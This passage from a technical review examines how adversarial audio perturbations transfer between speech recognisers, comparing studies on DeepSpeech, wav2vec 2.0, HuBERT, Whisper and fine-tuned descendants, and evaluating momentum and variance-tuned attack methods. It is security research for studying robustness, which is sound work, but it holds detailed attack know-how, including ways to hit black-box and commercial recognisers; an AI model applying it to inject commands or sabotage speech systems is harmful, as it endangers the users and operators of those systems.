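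To make the task as easy as they could, Abdullah and colleagues then replaced the unrelated command with the transcript that the model already ranked second for the clean recording, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". With this target, 40% of the high-confidence examples and 6.5% of the low-confidence ones transferred. With the third-ranked transcript, the rates fell to 31% and 3.0%. So perturbations transferred between these models to some extent, but not enough to replace one sentence with an unrelated one.

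Abdullah and colleagues attributed the poor transfer of attacks between speech recognisers to randomness in training. Graphics processors do not repeat a long calculation identically, so two training runs with the same seed still produce slightly different networks, and an attacker would have to predict those differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because developers also train image classifiers on graphics processors, and attacks do transfer between those classifiers.

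They allowed for one exception, an earlier attack called CommanderSong, which had transferred from Kaldi to the Chinese company iFlytek's recogniser, though not to DeepSpeech. They suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model, and that fine-tuning moves a model's decision boundaries too little to stop an attack. Later work supported this point.

### The reply: overfitted perturbations

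Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, attributed failed transfer to the perturbations rather than the models. In their view, the failed examples had overfitted to one DeepSpeech model and contained only weak features of the chosen words. They noticed, for instance, that DeepSpeech can recognise "weather" in about 120 milliseconds of audio, which is too short for anyone to say the word. The CTC loss permits this because it accepts any alignment that yields the text. Another recogniser may not detect the word in the same compressed signal.

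To test the idea, they kept Carlini and Wagner's gradient method but optimised the perturbation under simulated noise and confined it to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They used two-second clips of songs instead of speech, and ten everyday commands as the chosen phrases. The source model was version 0.1.0 of DeepSpeech. Five of the ten commands transferred:

| Chosen phrase | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft's speech service | SNR |
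|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 | 4.9–12.2 dB |
| how is the weather | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 | 5.1–6.2 dB |
| open the front door | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 | 5.3–8.5 dB |
| open the website | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 | 3.9–7.3 dB |
| turn off the light | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 | 4.9–9.3 dB |

For the other five commands they got fragments at best, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home".

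The last row is the strongest evidence for their view. "Turn off the light" worked in 87 of 92 cases on a commercial service of unknown design, but never on the next version of the source model. If similarity between the models mattered most, one would expect it to work more often on the next version than on the commercial service.

But these perturbations are very loud. At 5 dB, the perturbation has about a third of the energy of the music, and it lies in the frequency band that carries most of the information in speech. It may simply have sounded something like the spoken command to any recogniser. Chen and colleagues come close to saying this when they explain that the earlier examples failed because the features of the chosen phrase were too weak. Detecting a command in a signal that has strong features of that command is a different kind of mistake from misreading clear speech because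 of a faint hiss.

They also counted a success whenever the phrase appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's top five. This standard is generous, but it does not explain the disagreement, because the Carlini-Wagner examples of 2020 also failed the top-ten test. The reply establishes that failure to transfer is not an inherent property of speech recognition, contrary to what Abdullah and colleagues had suggested. It does not settle whether a quiet perturbation of ordinary speech can transfer.

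### Six factors

In 2022, a group with the same lead author looked for the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues first removed parts of DeepSpeech one by one, but transfer stayed at zero. So they started instead from a recogniser small enough for transfer to happen. It had about 250,000 weights, recognised the spoken digits one to nine, and kept the usual stages: MFCC features, a simple recurrent network (a plainer relative of the LSTM) and an output of characters for each frame.

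They trained five copies in exactly the same way and attacked each of them for 500 steps with no cap on the perturbation, keeping only examples with a confidence above 0.99. On average, 42% of the examples produced the chosen digit on another copy. Then they changed one thing at a time and retrained:

| Change to the digit recogniser | Transfer | Difference from 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Input type: pictures of digits instead of audio | 19% | −23 points |
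| MFCC features: trainable layers instead | 60% | +18 points |
| Recurrence: a convolutional layer instead | 88% | +46 points |
| Output type: one label per recording instead of a character sequence | 99% | +57 points |
| Vocabulary size: 30 words instead of 9 | 19% | −23 points |
| Sequence length: four digits per recording instead of one | 4% | −38 points |

The type of output has the largest effect on whether a targeted attack transfers. When a recogniser is a classifier that gives one label per recording, targeted attacks transfer almost every time. In a separate test on small MNIST digit classifiers, trained under the same general set-up, every targeted example transferred. Random differences between training runs affected those classifiers too, so these differences alone cannot explain why attacks on speech fail to transfer.

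Abdullah and colleagues' comparison of input types is very weak evidence about images in an ordinary classifier, though it seems to show that attacks on images transfer less well than attacks on audio. They unrolled each picture into a single line of 16,384 pixel values and fed it through the audio pipeline, including the MFCC stage. Pixels that were neighbours in the picture ended up far apart.

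They think the MFCC stage hinders transfer because it smooths the features, which in turn smooths the decision boundaries. Without the MFCC stage, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500. This fits the overfitting argument from the year before, since the later steps may have fitted the perturbation more and more closely to the source model. With the MFCC stage, the number of steps made no difference.

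Some of the effect of vocabulary size may be luck. If a perturbation makes the target model pick a wrong digit at random, it will hit the attacker's chosen digit one time in eight. With 30 words, the chance is one in 29. This difference could account for at most 9 of the 23 points.

The six effects come from experiments that made one change at a time to a toy recogniser, and they do not necessarily carry over to a large one. Replacing recurrence more than doubled transfer between the digit recognisers. But when Abdullah and colleagues trained full-size recognisers without recurrence on LibriSpeech, using a convolutional design called wav2letter, none of their examples transferred, so other obstacles were evidently enough to prevent it. They concluded that practical recognisers would stay robust to targeted transfer, because useful recognisers need a large vocabulary and long sequences.

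### Why a sentence is harder than a label

The effect of sequence length is close to what simple multiplication predicts, as with white-box targeted attacks. If each chosen word comes through on the target model with probability p, independently of the others, a sentence of n words comes through complete with probability

$$P(\text{whole sentence}) = p^n$$

A single digit transferred 42% of the time. Four digits should therefore transfer with a probability of 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, and the measured rate was 4%. Longer sentences quickly become hopeless unless p is very high:

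| Chance per word | 1 word | 4 words | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 3.1% | 0.02% | 3 in 100 million |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

A targeted attack on an image classifier has to produce only one label, but a targeted attack on a speech recogniser has to get every word right, so its chance of success falls as the sentence gets longer. An untargeted attack on speech doesn't have this problem. If a transferred perturbation spoils each word independently with a probability of 20%, the expected share of spoiled words is 20% whatever the sentence length, and a ten-word transcript has an 89% chance of containing at least one error.

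The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that every word has the same chance of success and that words succeed or fail independently. Two models may agree closely on one recording and poorly on another, so the words of a sentence tend to succeed together. In an encoder-decoder recogniser, getting the start of the chosen sentence right also makes the rest more likely. Without independence, a 90% success rate per word could mean anything from 0 to 90% for a ten-word sentence. The close match for four digits may also be partly accidental, because even without an attack the five copies agreed with one another less often on four-digit recordings (86%) than on single digits (92%).

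In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) made an image attack more demanding by requiring it to make a CIFAR-10 classifier rank several chosen classes in a chosen order. White-box success stayed above 95%. Transfer was above 30% when the attack fixed only the top class, but as the attack fixed more of the ranking, transfer dropped towards 10%, which they treat as chance level.

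They then tried a less demanding attack on speech recognition. They trained five small Conformers (Transformers with added convolutions) on LibriSpeech and aimed only to add the word "But" before the correct transcript. This attack transferred in 18% of cases on average. They compare this with the 0% that the 2020 study found for whole sentences, but that study used DeepSpeech, so the two results differ in the model as well as the target text.

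### Shared pretraining

By 2022 many recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, were pretrained on masked, unlabelled recordings (self-supervised learning) before they learned to transcribe. Olivier and Raj compared seven recognisers, three of them self-supervised, and tested transfer with PGD under an energy limit of 25 dB and with the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. All seven learned from LibriSpeech. The table gives the hours of transcribed speech used for fine-tuning.

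| Source model → target model | What else they share | PGD: WER against the true text | Carlini-Wagner: WER against the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer CTC → LSTM encoder-decoder | nothing | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM CTC → Transformer encoder-decoder | nothing | 34.3% | 108% |
| LSTM CTC → LSTM encoder-decoder | the whole encoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours → 100 hours | pretrained weights | 80.0% | 48.2% |
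| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours → 960 hours | pretrained weights | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base → large | pretraining method | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large → base | pretraining method | 37.5% | 62.7% |

A low figure in the last column means the attack worked. A WER of 48.2% against the chosen text means the recogniser produced roughly half of that text's words, even though the attack never used its gradients.

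The two LSTM models in the third row are the most closely related pair, since they have the same encoder and differ only in how they turn its output into text. The untargeted attack ruined the transcript, but hardly any of the chosen sentence carried over when the output stage changed. The bottom row is surprising because more than a third of the chosen text carried over between the large and base versions of wav2vec 2.0, even though they differ in size and have no weights in common.

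Another of their attacks used only the pretrained encoder, before it was fine-tuned for transcription. It pushed the encoder's representation of the perturbed recording away from that of the clean one, so it needed neither a transcript nor an output layer. At 20 dB this raised the WER of the two fine-tuned models built on that encoder to 82.3% and 96.4%. The WER was only 10.0% on the large wav2vec 2.0 model, which was pretrained with the same method but has its own weights, and ranged from 8.4% to 23.5% on the four models without self-supervised pretraining. The attack therefore transferred through shared weights, not a shared pretraining method.

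Olivier and colleagues followed this up with a much stronger targeted attack on 85 short LibriSpeech recordings. They added up the losses of two source models, a large wav2vec 2.0 and a large HuBERT (a self-supervised model that predicts cluster labels for masked stretches of sound), and ran PGD for 10,000 steps. A third model, which played no part in the gradients, determined which step's perturbation to keep. Then they tried the finished recordings on twelve other recognisers:

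| Target models | Words of the chosen sentence | WER against the true text, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Six self-supervised models, pretrained on the same collections of audiobooks as the three models behind the attack | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two self-supervised models, pretrained partly or wholly on other audio | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

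In the bottom row, the perturbations and models are the same in both columns, so only the attacker's goal differs. These four recognisers transcribed almost none of the attacker's chosen sentence, but most of their output was wrong. Counting only exact matches with that sentence would have shown no transfer.

The 81% success rate is for individual words, and the rate for complete sentences may be much lower. If each word succeeded independently, an eight-word sentence would come through complete only about 18% of the time. The result still differs sharply from the one in 2020, when the chosen sentences did not appear among the ten most likely transcripts.

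The paper gives the average SNR as 30 dB for ε = 0.015. For speech with an RMS level of 0.1, a perturbation that reaches this limit at every sample has an SNR of 16.5 dB. The attack penalises the perturbation's energy, so the perturbation may have stayed well below the limit. But the reported SNR may instead be too high, as the SNRs in Olivier and Raj's Whisper study seem to be.

To test whether pretraining or just the better attack explained the transfer, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models of the same architecture with and without pretraining, using a simpler attack of 1,000 steps on one source model. They scored how closely the output matched the chosen text at the character level. Two unrelated sentences score about 15 to 20% on this measure, so only scores above 20% count as partial success.

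Attacks made on well-trained pretrained models scored between 25 and 47% on other pretrained models, and at most 11% on models trained from scratch. Attacks made on models trained from scratch scored 2 to 4% on pretrained models, and 19 and 23%, about chance level, on other models trained from scratch. For targeted attacks to transfer, therefore, both models need the pretraining, and the wav2vec 2.0 architecture alone is not enough.

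The models trained from scratch were also less accurate, with clean WERs of 9.1% and 11.3%, which could have distorted the comparison. But a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech had a clean WER of 11.1% and was still an easy target, with attacks from the two large pretrained models scoring 43% on it. It was a poor source, however, and its own attacks scored 6 to 13% on those large models.

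These experiments also partly settle the argument about overfitting. Olivier and colleagues left dropout on during the attack. Dropout disables random parts of the source network at every step, so the perturbation can't rely on any one of them. Without it, the loss on the source model fell much faster but the perturbation no longer transferred, as Chen and colleagues would have predicted. However, dropout did not produce targeted transfer on models without self-supervised pretraining, so preventing overfitting is necessary here but not sufficient.

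Olivier and colleagues suggest that self-supervised learning has this effect because it makes different models learn the same features. Speech is so redundant that a person can follow it with most of the frequencies removed. A network trained only to transcribe can therefore rely on a subset of the available cues, and two such networks may learn different subsets. A network trained to predict hidden parts of the recording needs nearly all of them. A perturbation that produces a whole chosen sentence must alter many features at once, and most of those features would then be present in the other model too. This would also explain why transfer was weaker to models pretrained on other audio. But they did not measure the overlap between features, and they call the idea a hypothesis.

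### A public model and its descendants

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues tested whether keeping the model private protects it from attack. They fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech in each of three languages. They then computed untargeted perturbations on the public originals, using momentum PGD at 27 dB, and applied them to the fine-tuned models without querying those models beforehand. The table gives the WER of the fine-tuned models before and after the attack.

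| Fine-tuned model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% → 86.7% | 12.5% → 83.6% | 24.7% → 110.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 9.6% → 68.4% | 12.6% → 75.8% | 24.9% → 106.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (multilingual) | 12.2% → 86.2% | 19.8% → 109.9% | 22.9% → 105.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 84.0% | 14.2% → 97.9% | 24.7% → 97.3% |

On the fine-tuned models, the attack raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6% and the character error rate from 4.3% to 48.3%, which Nafez and colleagues describe as close to white-box strength. The same attack raised the average WER of the public models themselves from 24.5% to 136%. The increase was about 76 points on the fine-tuned models and 111 points on the public ones, so roughly two-thirds of the effect remained after fine-tuning. Although the attack was weaker on the fine-tuned models, their transcripts were no more useful than those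 of the public models.

More training data did not help much. Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Accuracy on clean speech kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only four or five points between 30 and 1,000 hours and was still about 82%. A likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a working model and takes small steps, and ordinary training on clean speech does not push the weights away from their original values, so the weights and gradients stay close to those of the original model.

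The results for Whisper separate the effect of common ancestry from that of self-supervised pretraining, which the results for wav2vec 2.0 do not. OpenAI trained Whisper on transcribed speech, without the self-supervised stage, yet models derived from it still share its weaknesses. Common ancestry is therefore enough for untargeted attacks to transfer, whatever the method of pretraining. Abdullah and colleagues had allowed for this exception in 2020. Self-supervised learning also makes transfer possible between models that have no weights in common.

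The experiment used only untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show how much of an attacker's chosen sentence a fine-tuned Whisper would still output. It also tested perturbations made on each public model only against models fine-tuned from it, so those made on Whisper may or may not work on a fine-tuned MMS-1B. The paper mainly presents TransferBreaker, a fine-tuning method that reduces the weakness inherited from the public model.

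### From CTC models to Whisper

The clearest reported failure of untargeted transfer comes from Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*. Their attack is built for live speech, where the attacker can't know what the speaker will say next. A language model predicts the next words from the first few seconds of speech, and a small network uses both the speech and the prediction to produce a three-second perturbation in one pass. They trained this network against a single recogniser, either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, with a limit of 20 dB, and then used it on another recogniser without retraining.

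The attack transferred between these two CTC models, both of which have a WER of about 2% on clean speech. The percentages in brackets give the share of the added errors that remained when the perturbation was tested on the other model.

| Speech heard before the attack | wav2vec 2.0: itself → HuBERT | HuBERT: itself → wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% → 19.1% (51%) | 21.2% → 12.0% (52%) |
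| 2 seconds | 32.7% → 19.0% (55%) | 25.2% → 3.9% (8%) |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% → 11.6% (46%) | 14.6% → 7.4% (43%) |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% → 9.1% (38%) | 15.0% → 6.7% (37%) |

Xie and colleagues point out that wav2vec 2.0 is the better source of transferable perturbations, and suggest that its training objective produces weaknesses that generalise more readily. The results don't really support this, because about the same fraction of the damage transferred in both directions, except in the two-second setting, and the attack trained on HuBERT was weaker to begin with. Olivier and colleagues, using a targeted attack, had found that the large HuBERT model was the best source of those they tried.

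On Whisper-small the attack did nothing. Four variants all left the WER within about 1.5 points of the 4% that the model scores on clean speech. Xie and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a stretch of corrupted sound.
- Training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio has made its representations more robust to local distortion.
- It takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT process the raw waveform with trained layers.

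They did not test these separately, but earlier results are relevant. Speech2Text is also an encoder-decoder that takes filterbank features instead of the raw waveform. The perturbations that Olivier and colleagues made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT still raised its WER from 3.5% on clean speech to 63%. In Olivier and Raj's comparison, an attack made on a CTC model raised the WER of an unrelated encoder-decoder from 4.1% to 34.3%. A decoder and a spectrogram may each weaken a transferred attack, but they don't reliably stop one.

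That makes Whisper's training data the more interesting candidate. Whisper handles random noise unusually well, but this gave it no visible advantage against PGD using its own gradients. A perturbation computed on an unrelated model falls between these two cases. The less it is related to Whisper's gradients, the more it resembles ordinary noise, which Whisper's training should help it resist. Repeating the attack on the same architecture trained on 1,000 hours of audio instead of 680,000 would test this explanation.

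The attack may also have been too weak to show anything about Whisper in particular. It altered only three seconds of each recording, did not optimise the perturbation for that recording, and never pushed the WER above 36% even on its own source model. The attack that worked on Speech2Text covered whole recordings, used two source models at once and took 10,000 steps. Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations do not transfer from CTC models to encoder-decoders, but testing one encoder-decoder with one kind of attack is not enough to establish that. Gao and colleagues' tests between Whisper and Speech2Text don't settle the question, since both are encoder-decoders with similar input. The missing experiment is to run the strong 2022 attack on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and test the resulting perturbations on Whisper.

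## Momentum and variance tuning on audio

At each step, PGD uses the sign of the current gradient only. The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) uses the sign of a running sum of gradients, and its variance-tuned form (VMI-FGSM) also corrects each gradient before adding it to the sum. Both methods were designed for images, to produce perturbations that transfer between models. Momentum also improves transfer between speech recognisers, though by less than between image classifiers, and variance tuning has so far not improved it further.

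### A running sum of gradients

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced this update:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big)$$

The sum g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how quickly older gradients lose weight. Setting μ = 0 keeps only the current gradient, which gives iterative FGSM, while μ = 1 weights all gradients so far equally.

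The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so each step adds a term of the same total size to g. Without it, late gradients could outweigh early ones, because the cross-entropy gradient grows as the correct class loses probability. Plain sign steps don't need this correction because they use only the sign of each gradient component.

Ignoring the gradient's size also discards information. Suppose the normalised gradients at one audio sample over four steps are the same for both attacks, at +1.0, −0.4, +0.9 and −0.4 times the average gradient size across the recording.

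| Step | Gradient | Plain sign step | Running sum, μ = 1 | Momentum step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +α | 1.0 | +α |
| 2 | −0.4 | −α | 0.6 | +α |
| 3 | +0.9 | +α | 1.5 | +α |
| 4 | −0.4 | −α | 1.1 | +α |

The gradients add up to +1.1, so the attack should raise this sample. The plain sign steps cancel and leave it unchanged, while momentum raises it by 4α. A decay factor of 0.5 would still keep all four steps positive, but barely (the sums are 1.0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.075), and with 0.3 the signs alternate again.

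Momentum also makes an attack slow to change direction. If the gradient at a sample points up for the first 25 of 50 steps and then down with the same strength, the sum with μ = 1 stays positive until it reaches zero at the last step, so the sample's value never decreases. With μ = 0.8, the value starts to decrease at the fourth step after the change, and with plain PGD it does so immediately.

### The gradients around the previous point

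Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, observed that momentum uses gradients only from points on the attack's own path. They added gradients from the surrounding region. At each step, their method draws N random points near the current one and computes

$$v_{k+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(x+\delta_k+r_i, y) - \nabla_x L(x+\delta_k, y)$$

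where every coordinate of $r_i$ is a random number between −βε and βε. Wang and He call v the gradient variance, although it is not a variance in the statistical sense. It is the average gradient of the neighbours minus the gradient at the point itself. The next step adds it to the new gradient $\hat g_k = \nabla_x L(x+\delta_k, y)$ before normalising:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\hat g_k + v_k}{\|\hat g_k + v_k\|_1}$$

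The correction $v_k$ comes from the previous point, $\delta_{k-1}$. Suppose the gradient at one sample was −0.4 there but averaged +0.2 over the neighbours, so $v_k$ is 0.2 − (−0.4) = +0.6. If the gradient at the current point is −0.3, the corrected value is +0.3, and the sign flips. If $v_k$ came from the current point instead, the current gradient would cancel out, leaving only the neighbours' average. The method therefore relies on the mismatch between a point and its surroundings lasting from one step to the next.

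Wang and He used N = 20 neighbours and β = 1.5, so a neighbour could lie further away than the perturbation limit. Each step then needs 21 gradients instead of one, so 50 steps take 1,050 gradients per recording, compared with 50 for PGD or MI-FGSM. Olivier and Raj ran 200 PGD steps on Whisper-medium in about two minutes. At that speed, 50 steps would take half a minute per recording with MI-FGSM and over ten minutes with VMI-FGSM, unless the hardware can process the neighbours in parallel.

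### Results on images

Dong and colleagues explained poor transfer as a kind of overfitting. A single FGSM step relies on a linear approximation and so underfits the source model, while many greedy steps overfit it because they can climb a peak in the loss that exists only in that model. Different models have similar decision boundaries, but each has its own odd regions. Momentum should carry the attack past these narrow peaks, much as it carries network training past poor solutions. Wang and He extended the comparison with training, so that the input corresponds to the weights, the source model to the training data, and transfer to generalisation. Averaging over neighbouring inputs should smooth away features of the loss that hold only at a single point.

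Both papers tested attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images, ε = 16 on a 0–255 scale, ten steps and μ = 1. The table gives success rates for perturbations made on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | Dong and colleagues |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | Dong and colleagues |
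| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | Dong and colleagues |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 43.6% | 42.4% | Wang and He |
| VMI-FGSM | 100% | 71.7% | 68.1% | Wang and He |

Iterating gave the attack a perfect success rate on the source model but made it less successful on the other models. Momentum more than doubled the success rate on those other models, and variance tuning added over 25 percentage points more. Neither lowered the success rate on the source model. The two MI-FGSM rows have the same settings but differ by about five points, presumably because of different images and small differences in code.

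Some of Dong and colleagues' other tests support the overfitting explanation. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, transfer gradually fell for iterative FGSM but stayed high with momentum. Momentum also made successive steps point in more similar directions. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still explains the gain this way. In Dong and colleagues' tests, transfer peaked at a decay factor of about 1.0. For variance tuning, Wang and He found that even a small neighbourhood (β = 0.2) helped considerably and that sampling more than 20 neighbours added little.

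Dong and colleagues also mention a more mundane explanation: steps in similar directions produce a perturbation with more total energy. In the four-step example, if α is ε/4, momentum moves the sample to ε while the plain steps leave it at zero, although both perturbations stay within the same cap. Momentum also did better in a separate test that limited total energy, but that result doesn't rule out this explanation. Each step's length was ε divided by the number of steps, so a run could reach the energy limit only if it never changed direction.

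Momentum worked even better with several source models. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three classifiers, the attack with momentum fooled Inception v3, which was not one of the three, 87.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% without momentum. Averaging the three losses instead gave 81.9% with momentum. Two recognisers with different vocabularies have no matching logits to average, so an attacker has to use the weaker method of averaging their losses.

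### Tests on five recognisers

Attacks on speaker recognition, which identifies the person talking, also use momentum. *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023) includes MI-FGSM among its methods, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) treats MI-FGSM and PGD as strong gradient attacks. For speech-to-text systems, the main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who applied PGD, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM to the waveform through their differentiable filterbank.

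They used Whisper-tiny, Whisper-base and three sizes of Speech2Text, each as the source in turn, and tested every perturbation on all five. The speech was the first 500 recordings of LibriSpeech's clean test set and the first 500 of LJ Speech, which has a single reader. All attacks were untargeted and took 50 steps. The two limits, ε = 0.0035 and ε = 0.002, correspond to average SNRs of about 30 and 35 dB. Here are some of the pairs on LibriSpeech at 30 dB, with the WER of the target model:

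| Source model → target model | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny → Whisper-base | 4.45% | 43.77% | 56.03% | 47.26% |
| Whisper-base → Whisper-tiny | 5.95% | 53.46% | 53.82% | 51.14% |
| Speech2Text-small → Speech2Text-medium | 3.34% | 26.69% | 32.39% | 31.11% |
| Speech2Text-large → Speech2Text-small | 3.72% | 49.65% | 49.42% | 49.65% |
| Whisper-tiny → Speech2Text-large | 3.08% | 13.59% | 18.26% | 17.23% |
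| Speech2Text-large → Whisper-tiny | 5.95% | 18.11% | 27.42% | 22.66% |
| Speech2Text-small → Whisper-base | 4.45% | 8.82% | 12.12% | 8.68% |

White noise at 30 dB changed the WER on LibriSpeech by at most 0.2 points on any of the five models, so even the weakest of these results exceeds the effect of added noise.

Single pairs can mislead. Across both datasets and both limits, there are 80 results in which source and target differ, and MI-FGSM caused a higher WER than PGD in 79 of them. The exception is the pair from Speech2Text-large to Speech2Text-small above, where the two are almost equal. Averaging the published results over the two datasets shows where the gains are:

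| Target model | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the source, 30 dB | 4.2% | 37.0% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| Same family, 35 dB | 4.2% | 27.6% | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| Other family, 30 dB | 4.4% | 14.5% | 18.6% | 17.8% |
| Other family, 35 dB | 4.4% | 11.2% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| The source model itself, 30 dB | 4.3% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| The source model itself, 35 dB | 4.3% | 91.6% | 83.9% | 81.1% |

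At 30 dB, momentum adds about four points whether or not the two models belong to the same family. But PGD transfers much less well between families, so momentum raises the number of added errors by about 40% between Whisper and Speech2Text and by only 13% within a family. This roughly fits the overfitting argument, since a less closely related model should share fewer of the source model's oddities.

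The attack between families is still weak. At 30 dB with momentum, the target model gets about one word in five wrong, so a reader could still follow most of the text. Over all pairs at that limit, momentum causes 22% more errors than PGD, whereas on images it more than doubled the success rate. The two measures are not directly comparable, because an image attack succeeds only when the label changes, and a modest rise in the loss can change the labels of many images at once.

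Variance tuning did not improve on momentum alone in these tests. VMI-FGSM caused a lower WER than MI-FGSM in 65 of the 80 results, and its average WER was 1.3 points lower at 30 dB and 0.3 points lower at 35 dB. It usually beat PGD, but its momentum can account for that. If Gao and colleagues used Wang and He's settings, VMI-FGSM required 21 times as much computation as MI-FGSM.

### The price on the source model

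On images, white-box success stayed at or near 100% with momentum. On speech at 35 dB, PGD degraded the source model more than MI-FGSM in nine of ten cases and tied in the tenth. For Speech2Text-medium on LibriSpeech, the WER was 100% with PGD, 79.2% with MI-FGSM and 81.0% with VMI-FGSM. The pattern is less clear at 30 dB, where six of the ten comparisons between PGD and MI-FGSM are ties at 100%.

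The results differ from those on images partly because success is measured differently. A slightly worse optimiser can still change every image's label and score 100%, but on speech it leaves more words of the transcript intact. Momentum optimises less well here, possibly because it changes direction slowly, especially if the decay factor was 1 over all 50 steps.

The true loss is probably larger than these figures show, because Gao and colleagues capped the WER at 100%. Of the 20 results for PGD on its own source model, 13 are exactly 100.00%. If they had capped each recording separately, nearly every recording would have had to reach the cap to produce those averages. They more likely capped the averages, so the actual WER could be well above 100%. The cap hardly affects the transfer results, which all stay below 60%.

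In these experiments, PGD is better than momentum for measuring how much damage an attack can do to a known model. Momentum is better for attacking an unknown model, and it adds almost no computation because it needs no additional gradients.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gao and colleagues give no error bars, so the size of chance differences has to come from elsewhere. One clue is that PGD gave Whisper-tiny a WER of 92.3% on LibriSpeech at 30 dB and 95.3% at 35 dB. A perfect optimiser could not do worse with the larger limit, so the optimiser alone can shift a result by three points or more. This makes the average gap between MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM too small to show that variance tuning is harmful. The gap between MI-FGSM and PGD is not large either, but 79 results out of 80 point the same way. (They are not 80 independent tests, because each set of perturbations supplies four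 of them.)

Some figures also look like copying errors:

- At 30 dB, the white-noise results for LJ Speech are identical to those for LibriSpeech on all five models. One of them gives Speech2Text-large a WER of 3.07% with noise, better than its 4.54% on the clean recordings.
- PGD from Whisper-tiny to Speech2Text-small has the same two results, 21.01% and 13.68%, on both datasets.
- On LJ Speech at 35 dB, PGD scores 26.75% from Whisper-tiny to Whisper-base and again in the opposite direction. Momentum's largest apparent gain at that limit, 11 points, depends on the second of these figures.

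A few wrong entries would not overturn such a consistent advantage for momentum, but they are a reason to distrust any single pair.

The printed equations leave it unclear what the attacks did. The MI-FGSM equation takes the sign of the current gradient plus a momentum term, with no normalisation or decay factor. The paper also gives no values for the step size, the number of neighbours or the neighbourhood size. The loss appears to have the wrong sign. Gao and colleagues define it as negative cross-entropy and then step in the direction that increases it, which would make the correct transcript more likely. Their results show that the program cannot have done this, so the error is probably only in the text. The missing settings matter more, because a poor choice of neighbourhood could by itself explain why variance tuning failed to help.

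Some of the four-point gain from momentum may also come from louder perturbations. The paper does not report a separate SNR for each attack, but if momentum pushed more samples to the edge of their range, its perturbations were louder than PGD's under the same cap. PGD's average transferred WER rises from 17.8% at the smaller limit to 23.5% at the larger one, which is 4.9 dB higher, so each decibel adds about 1.2 points. At that rate, an extra 3.5 dB would produce the whole gain. PGD's perturbation would be 3.5 dB quieter than one with every sample at the limit if its RMS level were two-thirds of ε, which is quite possible when gradient signs keep flipping. Scaling both perturbations to the same energy before testing them would show how much of the gain comes from a better direction.

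### Audio models that give one label

Some audio models take the same input as a speech recogniser but output a single label, like an image classifier. Testing momentum and variance tuning on them can help show whether the audio input or the transcript output makes these methods less effective.

In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied transfer among 14 speaker recognition models, which had to pick the right person out of ten. They used untargeted PGD with ε = 0.002, the smaller of Gao and colleagues' two limits. Transfer generally rose as the number of steps went from 2 to 30, whereas Dong and colleagues found that every additional step reduced transfer on images. With few steps, PGD transferred less well than FGSM, but with more steps it overtook FGSM on some pairs of models.

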